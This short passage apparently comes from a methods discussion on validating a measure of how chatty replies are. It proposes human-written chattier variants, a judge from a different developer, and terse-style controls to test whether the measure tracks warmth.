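A measure could pass this test and still miss a change in warmth if nobody thought to put warmth on the list of features. Writers could therefore also make some replies "slightly chattier" and "much chattier" in whatever way seems natural to them. If a language model writes these versions instead, it should come from a different developer than the judge, because a judge may favour text like its own. A further test would be to add the terse business style to the same 40 replies. A measure that scores any departure from plain prose as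 chatty would give these versions higher scores too.
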